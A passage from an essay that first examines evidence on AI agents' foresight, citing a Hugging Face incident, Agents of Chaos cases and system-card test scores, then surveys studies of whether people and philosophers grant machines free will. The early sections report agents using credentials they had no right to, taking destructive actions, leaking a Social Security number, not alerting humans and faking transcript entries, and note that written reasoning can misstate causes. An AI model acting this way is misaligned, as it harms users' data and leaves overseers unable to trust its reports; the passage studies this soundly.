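By contrast, the agents often wrote about effects on one another. They shared discoveries that would not help with their own tasks, and wrote that this would help their "peers". One considered an irreversible step that would probably ruin its own attempt, and reasoned that the result would have "high value to many". So they could represent effects on others and give them weight. But any effects they expected on Hugging Face rarely changed what they did.

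No agent alerted a human either. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so, one of which reasoned that reporting was not its task.

### Agents that stopped or asked

A few agents in the same incident held back. One judged the activity malicious and took no part. Another realised that it could reboot or delete machines that Hugging Face was using, and refrained because of the ethical risk, although it kept using credentials it had no right to. A third asked the other agents whether it should email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when one objected that the email would be unwanted contact or manipulation. The last two agents each identified one harmful act and avoided it while continuing with the rest, which is better evidence of foresight than a general refusal would be.

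*Agents of Chaos* also reports successes. Natalie asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file for her, although neither belonged to her. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the two agents later discussed the request, Doug warned that it was part of a suspicious pattern, and Mira wrote that it would stop complying with such requests. The same model, given much the same request, had detected a risk in one conversation but not in the other. Shapira and colleagues also describe an agent that refused to disclose a Social Security number but later sent an email containing it. Its refusal seems to have depended on how obvious the harm was in the request.

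Anecdotes like these don't show how often agents stop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) scores Sol and its two smaller sister models on several tests, using a scale where 1 is perfect. In one test, the model has to complete a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes and data. In another, it operates a computer and should ask the user before taking certain steps.

| What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
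|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user's data alone | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Leaves it alone and completes the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Asks about financial transactions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Asks about high-stakes messages | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Asks in general cases | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The high scores for asking are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because OpenAI trains its models to follow a written policy on when to ask and includes that policy in their instructions. A model that asks before every payment may be following the rule without anticipating any loss. Similarly, a model that did nothing would presumably leave the user's data alone every time. Sol scored 0.83 for leaving the data alone, but it both did so and completed the task in only 0.44 of cases.

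*Claude Code*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a test that took transcripts in which an agent had acted destructively, cut them off before that act, and had models continue. Continuing its own earlier transcripts, Opus 4.6 acted destructively about 40 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview about 15 per cent. So Opus 4.6 usually did something else, even though the transcripts were chosen because they had ended badly. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same summary, Mythos Preview failed a separate test of reckless actions 0.8 per cent of the time, and the older Opus 4.5 failed it 25 per cent of the time. Training can evidently change these rates a great deal, but the figures don't show whether the newer model foresees more harm or has only learned to be more careful.

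### How far to trust what an agent writes

Much of this evidence is text that the agents wrote, which can misrepresent what caused their actions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always A. The models picked A more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations were plausible but almost never included the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when reasoning models used a hint included in a question, they often left it out of their written reasoning. Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones may leave out such influences more or less often.

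An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of what information it had than of why it acted. Once an agent has written that an attack is out of scope, those words are part of the text it reads next, so it has that information when it continues. But the reason it gives for continuing, such as "peers doing it", may not be the real one. It might have continued anyway and written whatever justification suited the conversation. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because laboratory studies of models' internal states have found that a model can use information without writing it down.

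A confession written afterwards deserves even less trust. When Crane questioned the agent, it could read the record of its own commands, and anyone who read that record could have written that the agent had failed to check. One could give the same record to a different model and ask what had gone wrong, to see whether the confession contained anything more. If the answers match, the agent was probably interpreting its behaviour as an outside observer would, like people in the choice-blindness experiments who explained choices they hadn't made.

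Researchers could test reasoning written before an act by swapping the warning in the Mythos test transcripts and seeing whether that changes how often the model deletes the data.

The Hugging Face transcripts have further weaknesses. They were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, though METR found only small and obvious examples.

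### Rare failures and human ones

People hear about agents that destroy things but seldom about agents that check first. Shapira and colleagues recruited people to break their agents, and say they were looking for examples of failure, not estimating how common it is. In ordinary use, the rates can be very low. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reports from an earlier OpenAI document that Sol behaved destructively at a rate of 0.019 per cent in simulated internal use, compared with 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5. If Sol's rate applied to each task, a million tasks would produce about 190 destructive acts, enough for many news reports. These figures can't show how many of the other tasks involved foresight, since most tasks put nothing at risk.

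The number of agents in an incident can also be misleading. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one research model, and they were reading one another's messages, so the fact that 700 of them went ahead is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be.

People make the same mistakes. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab, working late to repair a database, deleted the data on the live server because he thought he was logged in to the spare one. He noticed within seconds, but most of the data was already gone, and the company permanently lost about six hours of its users' work. His mistake doesn't show that he failed to understand what deleting a database does. Shapira and colleagues also see human parallels in Ash's behaviour, since people overrate their own objectivity and find it easier to do harm when they believe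 they have a moral reason.

A single disaster therefore doesn't show that an agent can't foresee consequences, just as GitLab's disaster doesn't show that the engineer couldn't. Repeated trials are more informative. We would expect a person who had the label "live server, no backup" on the screen to stop almost every time. If an agent had the same warning in the text it was reading and still deleted the data in a large share of trials, a slip of attention wouldn't explain the failure.

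## What the public and philosophers believe about choice in machines

Someone could read the full record of a deletion by an AI agent, accept that the agent foresaw the loss, and still say that it did not choose, because it isn't conscious. Many philosophers would agree. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall quote writers who hold opposing theories of free will but all take it to require consciousness. They complain that few of these writers explain why, and suspect that the connection seems too obvious to examine. To find out why people make this connection, researchers have told them stories about agents that lack consciousness and asked whether those agents act freely.

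### Punches thrown without awareness

In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014), 166 people read about Jim, who has blindsight on his right side. Jim loses $100 to Larry at darts. Larry creeps up on him and silently sneers, and Jim punches him on the nose. The versions differed in whether Larry stood where Jim could see him or on his blind side, and in whether Jim was a violent man with "KILL" tattooed on his fist or a committed pacifist. Readers rated how far they agreed that Jim threw the punch of his own free will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

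In a second experiment, 144 people read about Jim, who has no conscious control over his left hand. It sometimes unbuttons his shirt while his right hand is buttoning it. This time, Jim punches Larry with either his left hand or his right.

| How Jim throws the punch | Violent Jim | Pacifist Jim |
|---|---|---|
| He consciously sees Larry | 5.64 | 5.06 |
| Larry is on his blind side | 4.17 | 4.21 |
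| With the hand he controls | 5.80 | 5.37 |
| With the hand he cannot control | 2.91 | 2.14 |

Consciousness made far more difference than whether the punch suited Jim's character. This is a difficulty for philosophers who think an act is free when it expresses the agent's values, whether or not the agent is conscious of them. But Shepherd concedes that readers of the second story may have thought that Jim's hand, not Jim, threw the punch.

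The blindsight story is closer to a test of awareness of consequences, since a man who doesn't know that someone is beside him can't expect to hit anyone. Readers still leaned towards saying that he acted freely. Some had not accepted the story, as 40 of the 99 who read that Larry was on the blind side said that Jim was aware of punching him. But 21 of the 59 who said he was unaware agreed that he had decided to do it, so a sizeable minority do not treat awareness as necessary for a decision.

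### A robot with a wallet

In his third experiment, Shepherd asked 179 people to imagine humanoid robots that look, talk and act just like people. One of them, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet on a café table, and either steals it or returns it. Some participants read that the robots feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do, and others read that they do none of these things. The conscious Sal scored 4.98 for free will and the nonconscious Sal 2.97. Ratings of whether Sal decided to take the wallet, and whether he was morally responsible, followed a similar pattern.

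Nahmias and colleagues used similar robots to find out which part of consciousness matters. In their first study, 324 students at Georgia State University read about either robots or humans doing ordinary things. One yells when a car door slams on its hand, another frees a dog's trapped paw, and a third hesitates between two brands of cereal. The students attributed less free will to the robots than to the humans, although both behaved identically. Whether the robots had learned from experience or been programmed with all their knowledge made no detectable difference.

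In the second study, 278 students were told outright whether the robots were conscious. The free-will scale combined eight statements, including that the robots can make choices, could do otherwise and control their actions. Robots described as conscious scored only about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Ratings of moral responsibility did not detectably differ.

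These effects are much smaller than Shepherd's. Consciousness accounted for about 34 per cent of the variation in his free-will ratings, setting aside the other factor he varied, while the published statistics for the second Georgia study imply about 1 per cent. The studies differed in their participants and questions, but the wording of the stories may matter more. Shepherd's nonconscious robots "do not *consciously* deliberate about what to do", which a reader could easily take to mean that they don't deliberate at all. The Georgia description did not mention deliberation. Some of Shepherd's large effect may therefore come from readers thinking that the robots don't deliberate, rather than that they don't feel.

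### Emotion as the missing link

The Georgia team also looked at how the description of the robots affected judgments of free will. Calling the robots conscious led students to attribute more emotions and sensations to them. The team then estimated how much each of these ratings predicted the free-will rating when the others stayed the same. Multiplying that estimate by the description's effect on the same rating gives the part of the description's effect on free-will judgments that occurs through that rating.

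| What students thought the robots could feel | Rise when the robots were conscious | Rise in free will per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral emotions, such as guilt and pride | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions, such as fear and happiness | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations, such as the smell of food | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.30, almost the whole effect. The description changed beliefs about sensations most, but those beliefs had little effect on judgments about free will.

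Nahmias and colleagues conclude that people think a free agent must be able to care how things turn out. Their own theory is that nothing matters to an agent that cannot feel the good and bad consequences of its choices, and that a free agent plausibly also foresees those feelings when it compares its options. This resembles Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. But people also make choices to bring about consequences they will never feel, as when a woman leaves her house to her children in her will. Nahmias and colleagues could reply that she feels something now when she thinks of them inheriting it.

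The statistics support this theory less than they seem to. The researchers assigned consciousness at random, but they measured beliefs about emotion rather than assigning emotion at random too. A student who found the robots more human for any reason might have given them higher ratings for both emotion and free will. A better test would describe some robots that feel emotions but have no sensations, and others that see and hear but have no emotions.

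Calling the robots conscious had no detectable effect on ratings of their ability to reason, which included imagining alternatives for future actions. So the students may have thought that a machine can think ahead without feeling anything, but that such a machine lacks some of what free will requires.

### What people mean by "conscious"

Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, interpret the robot studies differently. Other research suggests that most non-philosophers don't use the concept of phenomenal consciousness at all. Sytsma and Snater argue that in ordinary speech, being conscious mainly means being awake, aware and in control. One dictionary they quote in their *Supplemental Materials* gives "aware of what one is doing" as a meaning of the word. If participants understood the word this way, they thought of a nonconscious robot as being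 like a sleepwalker, and denied it free will for the same reason a court would deny that a sleepwalker acted freely.

This reading fits Shepherd's result better than the Georgia result, where beliefs about emotion seemed to explain the effect. It must also account for evidence that people treat feelings differently from other mental states. Scientific American describes a study by Bryce Huebner in which people were willing to say that a robot that acts just like a human believes triangles have three sides, but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants.

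None of these robot studies varied whether the robot knew what its act would do. Researchers could tell some people that Sal knows the man will be stranded without his wallet, and others that Sal doesn't know what a wallet is for. If they also varied whether Sal has feelings, they could compare how much knowledge and feelings affect people's judgments of whether Sal chose to take the wallet.

### Whether sympathy explains the results

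People might deny choice to anything they can't sympathise with, and mention consciousness only to justify the denial. This would explain why emotion seemed to matter in the Georgia study, since it is easier to sympathise with a robot that can suffer.

Shepherd's results suggest otherwise. Readers attributed about as much free will to Sal when he stole the wallet as when he returned it, although a thief is presumably harder to sympathise with. When Jim's uncontrolled hand threw the punch, readers were more inclined to say that he had decided to throw it if he was violent (3.06) than if he was a pacifist (2.03). Shepherd suspects that they wanted to blame the violent man.

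A large survey from 2007 also counts against the sympathy explanation. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people compared pairs of characters, including a frog, a baby, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. Their answers fell along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). They most wanted to avoid harming characters they rated high in experience, but thought those they rated high in agency deserved punishment for doing wrong. In Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), the psychologist Kurt Gray reports that respondents saw God as capable of moral action but not of much feeling. Most of them were at least moderately religious, so they may have been repeating what they had been taught. Still, people can evidently accept something as an agent even when they find its feelings hard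 to imagine.

Two later studies separate sympathy from judgments of ability. Kuster and colleagues, in *I saw it on YouTube*, examined 160 people's responses to online videos of robots. Unexpectedly human-like abilities seemed to make people see a mind in a robot, while its appearance may have done more to attract compassion. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) found that people judge machines more like humans when they see more agency in the machines, but not when they see more experience (the capacity to feel). Neither study asked about free will, so emotion could still affect whether people think machines have it.

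People may think that choosing takes a non-physical mind, which a machine presumably lacks. In a survey of 1,800 people in the United States and Singapore, belief in such a mind predicted belief in free will better than views about determinism did. But this finding was a correlation, and the question was not about machines.

### Beliefs about real machines

Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked about machines more realistic than imaginary robots that act just like people. Participants in Spain read about John, who is sitting in a self-driving car. In one version his hands are off the wheel, and participants judged whether the car acted freely. In the other he is touching the wheel, and they judged whether John acted freely. They also compared Sophia, a humanoid robot, with a team of human presenters by answering yes or no to whether each feels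 fear, can think, can plan and so on. Astobiza concludes that people attribute neither minds nor free will to machines.

List cites this study as a sign that the public's answer is broadly negative, but it had only 25 participants, whom Astobiza calls a convenience sample. The paper doesn't report how many said the car acted freely. It also treats two results with p-values above 0.1 as showing what makes people perceive a mind, although researchers would normally consider such results inconclusive.

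In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. They placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they judged a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. So people assign some responsibility to a machine they think feels almost nothing, although some participants may have taken "responsible" to mean only that the car causes the harm.

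In a survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that 67 per cent of 300 Americans allowed some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences. That figure includes everyone who didn't firmly rule it out, even people who thought it barely possible. The result seems to contradict the other survey, but the two are compatible if most people think it very unlikely, but not impossible, that ChatGPT has experiences.

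Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans once in 2021 and twice in 2023, 3,500 people in all. By 2023, people saw more of a mind in AI and were more concerned about its welfare, and 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect. In a 2024 survey by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, published in 2025, the median American gave a 5 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience already existed, and a 30 per cent chance that they would by 2034. The median AI researcher gave 1 and 25 per cent. We can learn little about choice from these surveys, because their questions are mainly about feeling and how people should treat AI.

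### What philosophers believe

In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers, and 1,785 responded. About 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people could have free will even if earlier causes determined everything they do. Another 19 per cent thought that people have free will and that it requires some events to be undetermined, and 11 per cent thought there is no free will. For a compatibilist, the fact that a program determines a machine's output is not enough to show that the machine doesn't choose, though she may have other reasons to think it doesn't, such as a lack of consciousness.

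About 3 per cent of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems at the time were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. For future systems, the figures were 39 and 27 per cent. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT appeared, so philosophers' views of current systems may have changed.

In 2025, Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 specialists similar questions, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that conscious computers are possible in principle and a 20 per cent chance that someone will have created one by 2030. People who study the subject probably take the possibility more seriously than their colleagues do, so these figures do not show that philosophers in general have changed their minds.

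### What a shared intuition is worth

Surveys and stories can show what the ordinary concept of a free choice includes. This matters to List because he intends his three conditions for free will to capture common sense. A zombie would meet all three, but most of Shepherd's participants would not attribute free will to a robot that behaved just like a person but lacked consciousness. If they denied it free will because it feels nothing, List's account leaves out something that ordinary people think necessary. But they may agree with him if they took "nonconscious" to mean that the robot doesn't know what it is doing.

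Even a universal intuition could be mistaken. Nahmias and colleagues point out that whenever we have met an agent that seemed autonomous and responsible, we have also assumed that it was conscious. We therefore can't tell from experience whether consciousness is part of what makes such agents free or merely always accompanies their freedom. Public opinion also doesn't determine whether a machine has experiences, so if ChatGPT has none, it won't gain any when more people come to believe that it has them.

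Shepherd thinks philosophers should either explain why consciousness is necessary or justify giving up a belief so central to how people judge one another, though he doesn't claim that popular opinion settles the matter. King and Carruthers have taken the second option, arguing that people are excused for lacking information but not for lacking feeling. To complete their case, they would also need to explain why so many people come to believe that a machine without feelings cannot act freely.
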